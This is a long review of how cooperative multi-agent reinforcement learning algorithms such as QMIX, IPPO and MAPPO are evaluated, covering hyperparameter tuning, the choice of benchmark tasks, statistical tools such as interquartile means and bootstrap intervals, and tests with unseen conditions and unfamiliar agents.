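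The argument is partly circular. This definition excludes the payoff game from purely cooperative tasks, even though its two players share every reward. Saying that QMIX suits purely cooperative tasks is then close to saying that it suits the tasks it can represent. Some battles may not qualify either, because a unit that retreats to draw enemies away gives up its own chance to do damage so that others can do more.

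Hu, Cui and colleagues agree that just removing the constraint is a mistake. When they removed it from QMIX, the algorithm performed very poorly on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. They then based the learning target on the actions agents actually took next, instead of those with the highest estimates, and gave agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The resulting algorithm beat QMIX on 3s_vs_5z, corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, in five runs each. Neither change consistently helped ordinary QMIX, so the gain doesn't seem to come from these additions alone.

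They also prove that in single-state games, when agents mostly choose the actions they currently estimate to be best, any solution in which those actions don't form the best joint action is unstable, and learning moves away from it. This suggests that the constraint is one of several ways to guide learning toward the best joint action.

But the 2021 results don't fit the paper's explanation that QMIX lost because its structure prevents it from finding the best solutions. With per-map tuning, QMIX had reached at least 93% on all three of those maps. According to the abstract, the unconstrained method also "consistently outperforms" monotonic baselines, but the appendix includes two exceptions. On 5m_vs_6m it reached about the same level as QMIX but more slowly, and on MMM2 the two performed very similarly.

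### Simple PPO methods

While some researchers were improving on QMIX, others found that a much simpler method, IPPO, could match it. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested IPPO in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* It beat QMIX on the three maps where QMIX had originally won no games, and it also beat an early version of MAPPO from another group. A few months later, Yu and colleagues published tests of IPPO, MAPPO and QMIX. The table gives median win rates from both studies.

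| Map | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 | QMIX, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80% | 0% | 98.4% | 100% | 84.4% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60% | 9% | 84.4% | 88.3% | 9.4% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90% | 80% | 82.8% | 84.4% | 82.8% |

In the 2020 results, MAPPO's extra information about the whole team appeared to hurt its performance. By 2021, MAPPO's win rate on corridor had risen from 0% to 100%, and the difference from IPPO had almost disappeared. Both versions of MAPPO had the same basic design, so the details of implementation and training must have mattered a great deal.

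Yu and colleagues identify several such details, including what the value function receives as input. SMAC's summary of the whole battle leaves out facts specific to each agent, such as its identity and available actions. A value function that used only this summary did worse on the harder maps than one that also received the agent's own observation. Giving the value function all the agents' observations joined end to end worked badly, especially for large teams.

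Reusing data too often also hurt performance. MAPPO did particularly badly on MMM2 and corridor with 15 passes over each batch, while 5 or 10 passes worked well. Splitting each batch into four parts made MAPPO fail on every map selected for the test, whereas leaving the batch whole was best on 22 of 23 maps.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO depends on PPO's limit on how much a policy can change in each update. Without this limit and a similar one on the value function, IPPO did poorly on all six maps they tested. Lowering the learning rate, which also makes updates smaller, didn't solve the problem. They suggest the limit prevents sudden policy changes that would disrupt an agent's partners.

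They describe their tuning as mild, but their published settings include 11 combinations for 17 maps. Yu and colleagues searched equally large sets of settings for each method they tuned, but their QMIX won only 9.4% of its battles on 6h_vs_8z, while Hu and colleagues' QMIX won 84% with its general settings. Searching the same number of settings for each algorithm is fair only if the search includes values that suit each one.

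Across all 23 SMAC maps in Yu and colleagues' results, MAPPO's win rates average 97%, IPPO's 95% and QMIX's 87%. With the same amount of training, MAPPO matched or beat RODE, a more elaborate method that learns roles for agents, on 10 of 14 maps. Part of the rise in SMAC scores came from longer training, which raised MAPPO's win rate from 51.6% to 90.6% on MMM2 and from 65.6% to 89.1% on 5m_vs_6m.

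Results from other games suggest differences between algorithms that SMAC couldn't show. In two-player Hanabi, IPPO averaged 24.00 points and MAPPO 23.89. With five players, IPPO averaged 20.75 and MAPPO 23.04, so MAPPO's use of information about the whole team became helpful. In six scenarios from Google Research Football, a simulated football game, PPO scored in 66% to 95% of attempts and QMIX in at most 16%, a much larger gap than in StarCraft.

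SMAC's lack of conflicts probably helped IPPO as well. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also tested IPPO in a hunting game with a penalty of 2 for a failed joint capture, where it failed in the same way as many other methods. They suspect that agents in StarCraft avoid this failure because they can coordinate over a series of steps instead of all having to choose correctly at once. IPPO's success therefore shows that it is a strong method for SMAC, but not that researchers can ignore problems that SMAC seldom contains.

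### When every method wins

By 2021, scores on many SMAC maps were so high that even a very good new algorithm could hardly improve on them. In Yu and colleagues' results, MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX all won at least 95% of their battles on 12 of the 23 maps.

Suppose a researcher trains two algorithms with five seeds each and tests every trained team in 32 battles. Each algorithm fights 160 battles, and one wins 97% of them and the other 99%. If the battles are independent, the standard error of the difference is

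√(0.97 × 0.03/160 + 0.99 × 0.01/160) ≈ 0.0156,

or 1.56 percentage points. The two-point difference is about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. To reach two standard errors, each algorithm would have to fight about 390 battles.

This calculation ignores differences between training runs. If the true win rate also varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error rises to about 2 points, and the observed difference is only one standard error. More battles with the same five teams wouldn't reduce the error from seed variation, so the researcher needs more training runs.

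The number of test battles also limits how finely scores can differ. Yu and colleagues tested each team in 32 battles at a time, so one extra win raises the win rate by 3.1 percentage points. On 3m, MAPPO's median win rate was 100% and QMIX's was 96.9%, a difference of one battle in 32.

A real rise in win rate from 97% to 99% would be important because it would cut defeats by two-thirds. On an easy map, however, the difference may only reflect slightly better tuning. Harder tests such as SMACv2 leave more room for algorithms to differ, but the baselines still need tuning.

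### Learning from recorded data

The same problem has appeared in offline learning, where agents learn only from recordings of earlier play. Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues (2024), in *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL*, examined five papers from leading venues. They trained four simple baselines on the earlier researchers' data, with ten seeds and fixed settings for each benchmark, and compared the results with the published scores. On 35 of 47 datasets, the best of their baselines matched or beat the best published method.

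One baseline was behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions. Another trained each agent independently with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which keeps value estimates low for actions that the recordings don't support. Neither used information about the whole team.

The count of 35 somewhat favors the baselines because it uses the better one for each dataset and includes cases where the difference from the best published method wasn't statistically significant. Formanek and colleagues also couldn't obtain the data from two of the five papers. But many of the baselines' wins were large, so the published methods had evidently been tested against weak competitors.

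Part of the confusion came from using one name for different baselines. All five papers compared their method with a multi-agent version of CQL, but the versions differed and the papers often gave few details. Formanek and colleagues tried two plausible versions, one based on QMIX and one on MADDPG. The MADDPG version did better on the SMAC map 8m, and the QMIX version did better on 5m_vs_6m. A claim to have beaten "multi-agent CQL" therefore means little unless readers know which version was used.

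The length of training could also change which algorithm scored higher. On 8m, the QMIX version was ahead of behaviour cloning after 25,000 updates but behind after 50,000. When agents can practise in a simulator, researchers can test them regularly and keep the best version. Offline learning is supposed to work without such tests, so using the scores to choose when to stop training gives an algorithm help that it wouldn't have in real use.

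### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have found similar problems on other tasks. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that established methods such as MAPPO and QPLEX were the most consistent across cooperative benchmarks. EOI, EMC and MASER, three methods designed to improve exploration, had led on SMAC or Google Research Football but did much worse than the standard methods on most other benchmarks. They sometimes failed completely even on tasks with rare rewards, where better exploration should help most. QPLEX generally outperformed QMIX, which it had not done in Hu and colleagues' SMAC tests, so at least one of QMIX's successors does seem to offer an advantage on other tasks.

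The largest study of settings is *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), with 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks based on robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. Li, Mao and colleagues trained MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a variant of MAPPO, changing one of 15 settings at a time. They used analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in results came from each cause. The settings had more influence than the choice of algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks, so tuning matters outside small test worlds too. Combining the settings that worked best improved performance by 52.6% on average.

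Whether tuning or the choice of algorithm appears to matter more depends on which settings and algorithms a study includes. Li, Mao and colleagues tried learning rates that differed by a factor of 100, and an unsuitable learning rate can make any algorithm perform badly. They also compared only three algorithms, two of them closely related. A narrower range of settings or more varied algorithms could have made the choice of algorithm look more important.

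Their results also suggest that settings that work well on a benchmark may work badly on a robot. Yu and colleagues recommend normalizing the value function's targets, which never hurt training in their tests. Li, Mao and colleagues found that PopArt, a common way of doing this, can make teams less robust to disturbances in their observations or actions. Researchers who tune only for the score in an undisturbed simulator wouldn't notice this loss of robustness.

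Some researchers now tune more carefully. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tuned IPPO, MAPPO and a newer method, HyperMARL, over the same sets of values, with five seeds per combination. It tuned a fourth method separately, with three seeds. *Coordination Matters* (2026) judged each combination by its average over the last fifth of the tests during training, so a brief lucky peak counted for little. It chose settings on a small, a medium and a large version of the problem and reused them for other tasks of similar size, which makes it harder to fit the settings to a single task. Reporting results only on tasks left out of the tuning would be stricter still.

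## How the choice of test tasks decides which algorithm wins

Even if every algorithm is well tuned, researchers have to choose which tasks to compare them on. SMAC alone has more than 20 maps, and most papers use only a few. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) surveys how researchers make this choice and shows that it can change which algorithm wins.

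### Two surveys of published papers

The survey covers 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning from 2016 to 2022. Many tested their algorithms on a single benchmark, typically on a few of its scenarios. A third of the 75 papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty, so readers couldn't tell whether a new algorithm's lead was larger than the usual difference between runs of the same algorithm.

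QMIX was the most popular algorithm in the survey, so Gorsane and colleagues could compare the scores that different papers reported for it. These scores varied widely on several SMAC maps. On MMM2, differences in SMAC version and training length explained some of the spread, but papers that matched on both, and on every other detail they mentioned, still gave different scores.

Two results from outside the survey show how large such gaps can be. On the MMM2 map, QMIX won 98% of its battles in Hu and colleagues' results, even before any tuning for that map, but only 38.3% in the QSIM paper. QSIM also fell well short of 98%.

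A year later, some of the same researchers repeated the exercise in *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023), adding 29 papers from April to December 2022. Researchers were using fewer of SMAC's easy maps, an improvement, but SMAC and MPE were still the most common benchmarks, and few papers used foraging or warehouse tasks. QMIX's reported scores still varied widely on all but the easy maps, and a fifth of the papers didn't explain how they combined results from several runs.

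The share of papers that report no measure of spread seems to have fallen from 33.8% to 31%, a change of less than one paper in a sample of 29. Singh and colleagues describe these figures as the share that did report one, but 33.8% matches the third of papers that the earlier survey counted as not reporting one.

### Six maps instead of fourteen

To show why the choice of maps matters, Gorsane and colleagues used the public data from the experiments with which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced SMAC in 2019. The data included five runs each of QMIX, VDN, IQL and COMA on 14 maps. COMA judges each agent's action by comparing it with what the agent could have done instead.

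Gorsane and colleagues first analysed all 14 maps. They estimated how likely each algorithm was to beat each of the others, how its scores were distributed, and how quickly it learned. The results agreed with the original paper, in which QMIX was the best of the four algorithms and learned fastest.

They then kept only six maps, two from each of three difficulty levels, which is a common selection in published papers: corridor, 5m_vs_6m, 2s_vs_1sc, 6h_vs_8z, bane_vs_bane and 3s_vs_5z. With the same runs and statistical methods, QMIX and VDN now performed equally well, and VDN learned faster.

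This is probably partly because QMIX had won no battles on corridor or 6h_vs_8z in 2019, so it could at best tie with VDN on those two maps. They made up a third of the smaller set but only a seventh of the full one.

There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, so this example shows that the ranking can change but not how often. But researchers who see their results before choosing the maps can produce a lead even when two algorithms are equally good on average. Suppose the gap between the algorithms' win rates is normally distributed across maps, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The six most favourable maps out of 14 would then show an average lead of about 4.3 points. The standard error for six maps chosen in advance would be 5/√6, or about 2 points, so a reader who didn't know about the other eight maps would find this lead convincing. A researcher could produce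 a similar effect without intending to mislead anyone, by dropping the maps on which a new method was slow to learn.

Gorsane and colleagues recommend that each benchmark's designers name a fixed set of tasks that every paper must use. This would prevent selective reporting, but it wouldn't ensure that the designers choose good tasks. It could also encourage researchers to tune their algorithms to the same few maps. By 2021, the best methods were already winning nearly every battle on most of the popular maps.

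### Rankings in other worlds

Changing the benchmark can alter the ranking of algorithms much more than changing the map. When Papoudakis and colleagues compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks, QMIX did well in MPE and StarCraft. In Tag, an MPE task in which agents chase a prey, QMIX had the highest score of the nine, 31.2, compared with 18.5 for MAPPO. On the StarCraft map MMM2, QMIX scored 18.4 and MAPPO 17.8. But in the small warehouse with four robots, MAPPO scored 49.4 and QMIX 0.3.

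Papoudakis and colleagues blame rare rewards for QMIX's poor results in the warehouse. QMIX has to use the team's reward to learn how much each agent's actions contributed, and that reward is nearly always zero there.

The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the algorithms trained for different lengths of time. The four that reuse old episodes, including QMIX, trained for 4 million steps in the warehouse, and all four failed. One of them, IQL, failed even though it doesn't have to divide up a team value. The other five algorithms trained for 40 million steps, and four of them learned to deliver shelves. Short training could therefore account for much of the result.

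A more recent comparison, *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* by Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, removes this difference by giving 11 algorithms the same number of steps on each task (40 million in the warehouse). The table shows seven of the algorithms on four tasks, each scored on its own scale. MAA2C resembles MAPPO but updates its policy only once per batch of episodes. CDS builds on QPLEX and encourages agents to behave differently while sharing useful experience. In Cooperative Pong, two agents see the game as images and try to keep a ball in play.

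| Method | Foraging, 20 by 20 grid, 5 agents | Warehouse, 4 robots, hard version | Overcooked, Cramped Room | Cooperative Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0 | 200 |
| QPLEX | 0.00 | 11.7 | 87 | 198 |
| CDS | 0.00 | 27.4 | 187 | 197 |
| MAPPO | 0.57 | 17.1 | 280 | 13 |
| MAA2C | 0.78 | 6.9 | 287 | 0 |
| EMC | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0 | 197 |
| MASER | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0 | 104 |

QMIX was nearly perfect in Pong and learned almost nothing in the other three tasks. MAA2C scored highest in foraging and Overcooked but failed in Pong. A researcher could make either algorithm look far better than the other by testing on only one of these tasks.

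QMIX still failed in the warehouse with ten times as many steps as before, although this version of the task was harder. Short training is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But QPLEX also learns from a shared value, and it delivered some shelves, so rare rewards don't defeat every method of this kind. (Its runs differed a lot, with an interval of 10.8 on either side of the average.)

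The exploration methods EMC and MASER also failed in the first three tasks. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that both methods use their value estimates to decide what the agents should explore. If the agents have hardly ever received a reward, those estimates mean little, and the methods direct the agents toward irrelevant goals. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would take an experiment that changes only how the methods choose what to explore.

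Small changes to one task could also change how the algorithms ranked. With three agents and two food items, QMIX collected 94% of the food on an 8 by 8 foraging grid but none on a 9 by 9 grid, while QPLEX went from 63% to 60%. In Simple Spread, QPLEX was the best of the 11 methods with four agents and the worst with eight.

Some of these failures may come from unsuitable settings. Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly used the settings recommended by each method's inventors, or the defaults of a standard library, because preliminary tests had suggested that tuning made no significant difference. But tuning changed results so much in StarCraft that a wider search might eliminate some of the zeros. QMIX's failure in the warehouse is more convincing than most, because it also failed there after Papoudakis and colleagues tuned it for that benchmark. The comparison also uses only five runs and 75%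 intervals, which are little more than half as wide as the usual 95% intervals, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

Readers usually want results from many tasks summarized in a single score, with some indication of its uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends several tools for this, and Gorsane and colleagues adopted them for multi-agent research.

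The first is the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Suppose an algorithm has two runs on each of four maps, with these win rates.

| Map | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The interquartile mean drops the two lowest scores, 0.00 and 0.10, and the two highest, 0.95 and 1.00. It averages the remaining four, which gives (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.90)/4 = 0.70. The ordinary mean of all eight scores is 0.61.

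A stratified bootstrap estimates how much this number depends on luck in training. For each map, a program draws two runs at random from that map's results, and it may draw the same run twice. It then calculates the interquartile mean of all the drawn runs and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these means form the interval, which here runs from 0.55 to 0.86. Another algorithm with an interquartile mean of 0.75 might therefore be no better.

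Agarwal and colleagues tested these tools on single-agent Atari games. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 games, then drew small samples of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. Comparing algorithms reliably by their median score, a common summary, would take 50 to 100 runs. Confidence intervals for the interquartile mean were much narrower. They were fairly accurate with ten runs but too narrow with three.

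The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of one algorithm beats a run of another on a randomly chosen task. On Procgen, a collection of procedurally generated games, several published improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the algorithm they were meant to improve on. The measure doesn't account for the size of each win, so a tiny gain on every task can score the same as an enormous one.

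The interquartile mean can hide improvement on the tasks where an algorithm scores lowest. This matters for multi-agent tasks, where algorithms often either succeed or fail completely. In the example, it excludes both scores from map D. If a better algorithm raised both to 0.45 and changed nothing else, they would still be the two lowest scores, and the interquartile mean would still be 0.70. Agarwal and colleagues suggest also reporting the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. With a target of 1, the improvement on D would reduce the gap from 0.39 to 0.29.

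A performance profile shows the share of runs that scored above each threshold, so it doesn't reduce the results to a single summary. In the example, 75% of runs score above 0.2 and 38% above 0.85, so a reader can see that a quarter of the runs failed. The profiles of two algorithms often cross because one fails less often while the other scores higher when it succeeds. Which algorithm is better then depends on what it will be used for.

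Before pooling scores from different tasks, researchers must put them on a common scale. Gorsane and colleagues give the worst algorithm on each task 0 and the best 1, so an algorithm's score depends on which others are in the comparison. If algorithm A earns a reward of 90 and algorithm B earns 100, A scores 0. Adding a third algorithm that earns 0 raises A's score to 0.9. Including a weak baseline can therefore change how much each task contributes to the final ranking.

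Their protocol also calls for ten training runs and a final test of the best policy found during training. Testing that policy again in 320 new episodes reduces the role of luck, but the scores still can't be compared with end-of-training scores from other papers. Agarwal and colleagues warn against comparing one algorithm's best score during training with another's score at the end, and found that doing so had made one Atari method look better than another that was probably superior.

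Gorsane and colleagues used these tools on both the 14 maps and the six, and QMIX and VDN still switched order. The bootstrap resamples the runs but keeps the maps fixed, so its interval doesn't cover how results would differ on other maps.

### Tests on unseen conditions

In StarCraft experiments, agents are usually trained and tested on the same map under the same conditions. Testing them under new conditions can show whether what they learned generalizes. CAMAR, the continuous pathfinding benchmark, has three tiers of such tests.

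| Tier | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | One map setting | The same setting, with new start and goal positions |
| Medium | One map setting | All 12 settings, which differ in obstacles and number of agents |
| Hard | Any maps except one collection of city streets | Those street maps, with new numbers of agents |

The easy tier can expose agents that have memorised particular routes. A policy could pass it and still fail when the map is more crowded than in training, for example with 32 agents instead of eight. The medium tier would reveal this, although one of its 12 tests repeats the training setting. The hard tier tests whether a policy that works among scattered obstacles or in artificial mazes also works on real street layouts. An algorithm that does well on the first two tiers and fails on the third has probably learned to exploit features of the generated maps.

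Pshenitsyn and colleagues based the tiers on Gorsane and colleagues' protocol and ask for interquartile means with bootstrap intervals. But they reduced the default number of training runs from ten to three, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals are too narrow with three runs. Each run is tested in 1,000 episodes, which measures that policy's score precisely but not how much another training run's score would differ.

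Two papers from October 2026 made opposite choices about this trade-off. *TANDEM*, which proposes a way to combine centralised and decentralised value estimates, trained one policy per method on about 12,000 generated worlds and tested it on 100 others. This checks well whether a policy works in new worlds. But as the paper acknowledges, it compares individual policies, and a single run can be lucky, as QMIX's best run on MMM2 was in 2019.

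*GARDEN* (2026), which automates the design of reward functions, trained ten policies for each held-out condition, using the same ten seeds for every reward function. Its results therefore reflect variation between training runs, but not between searches for a reward function, because the search ran only once. The paper also discloses that the researchers had looked at one of the held-out StarCraft-style scenarios during pilot tests. This matters because a scenario no longer counts as unseen if it has influenced the design.

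### Unfamiliar agents

In a multi-agent world, the other agents are also part of the test conditions. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark built around this idea. Melting Pot began with 21 games and more than 80 test scenarios. The games include competition and mixed motives as well as teamwork, so each agent has its own reward.

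Agents can train in a game without limit, but never with the agents that will join them in the test. The designers trained those agents, called the background population, separately to behave in particular ways. In Clean Up, for example, players harvest berries, which stop growing unless someone cleans the river. One background agent cleans only if others are cleaning.

In resident mode, the tested agents outnumber the unfamiliar ones, which tests whether their way of cooperating still works with a few outsiders present. In visitor mode, the unfamiliar agents are the majority, and the tested agents may have to recognise and follow their conventions. Another test fills every position with copies of one policy, which exposes agents that have specialised in one job and rely on others to do the rest.

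Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in a normal version and a "prosocial" version that trained on the group's shared reward. In two games, Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, the prosocial versions of two algorithms scored about as well as the normal ones during training. When they played with unfamiliar agents, their scores fell closer to those of random play. They had trained only with cooperative partners, so they hadn't learned to protect themselves against selfish ones.

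Prosocial agents did worse overall, but in Clean Up they were the only ones to do significantly better than random. So the ranking depends on the game even within Melting Pot. The results come from a single training run per algorithm and game, although each run produced several agents.

A paper can use Melting Pot without testing how agents perform with unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024), which studies communication between agents, trained and tested its agents on four of the original games and left out the scenarios that introduce such partners. This was a reasonable way to study how well agents cooperate with familiar partners, but a Melting Pot score in a results table doesn't necessarily mean that the agents can handle unfamiliar ones.

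The same approach now extends to agents built on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports on a contest modeled on Melting Pot. Some entries did well in particular scenarios, but few did well across very different ones.

### Tasks that don't need the skill

More runs make an average more precise, but they don't change what the tasks require. A thousand runs on the SMAC map 2s3z would give an excellent estimate of an algorithm's win rate there, but they wouldn't show that its agents react to what they see, because open-loop agents win just as often on that map.

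Combining tasks can make this problem worse. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, two of which require memory. Algorithm X scores 0.95 on each of the eight ordinary tasks and 0.20 on each memory task, while algorithm Y scores 0.90 and 0.80. Y has the higher mean, 0.88 to 0.80. But the interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of the scores, which includes every result from the memory tasks, so X wins by 0.95 to 0.90. If the paper's claim is about memory, this ranking is backwards, and additional runs would only make readers more confident in it. Reporting the two groups of tasks separately would solve the problem, if someone knows which tasks belong in which group.

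The choice of test scenarios may have affected the ranking in a contest based on Melting Pot, in which 23 teams competed and the final round used 51 held-out scenarios. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used labels describing which cooperative abilities each scenario demands, and fitted a statistical model to infer each entry's strength in each ability from its scores across scenarios. The top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that demanded no cooperative abilities, and some lower-ranked entries seemed to be better cooperators. The contest's organisers had separately reported that the winner used hand-written rules tailored to particular games. Tešić and colleagues suspect that at least one leading team had concentrated on situations where cooperation brought little advantage.

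Another approach is to measure the agents' behaviour. *Coordination Matters* compares nine methods on problems in which agents divide tasks among themselves. On two small versions, with three agents and six tasks, the best method and five others were statistically tied on how quickly the team completed tasks. The paper therefore also records how varied the agents' assignments are and how often an agent is forced to wait. These measures can show that two equally fast teams work in different ways, but not which way is better unless the difference affects speed in some other task, such as one with more agents or less room.

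Labels like those in the Melting Pot contest would also help on cooperative benchmarks, provided they are accurate. Tešić and colleagues recommend refining the ones they used. Experiments can check some labels, for example by comparing agents with and without memory. In many of the scenarios that Tessera and colleagues audited, agents without memory did just as well, so a high score on those scenarios is weak evidence that an algorithm has learned to remember.
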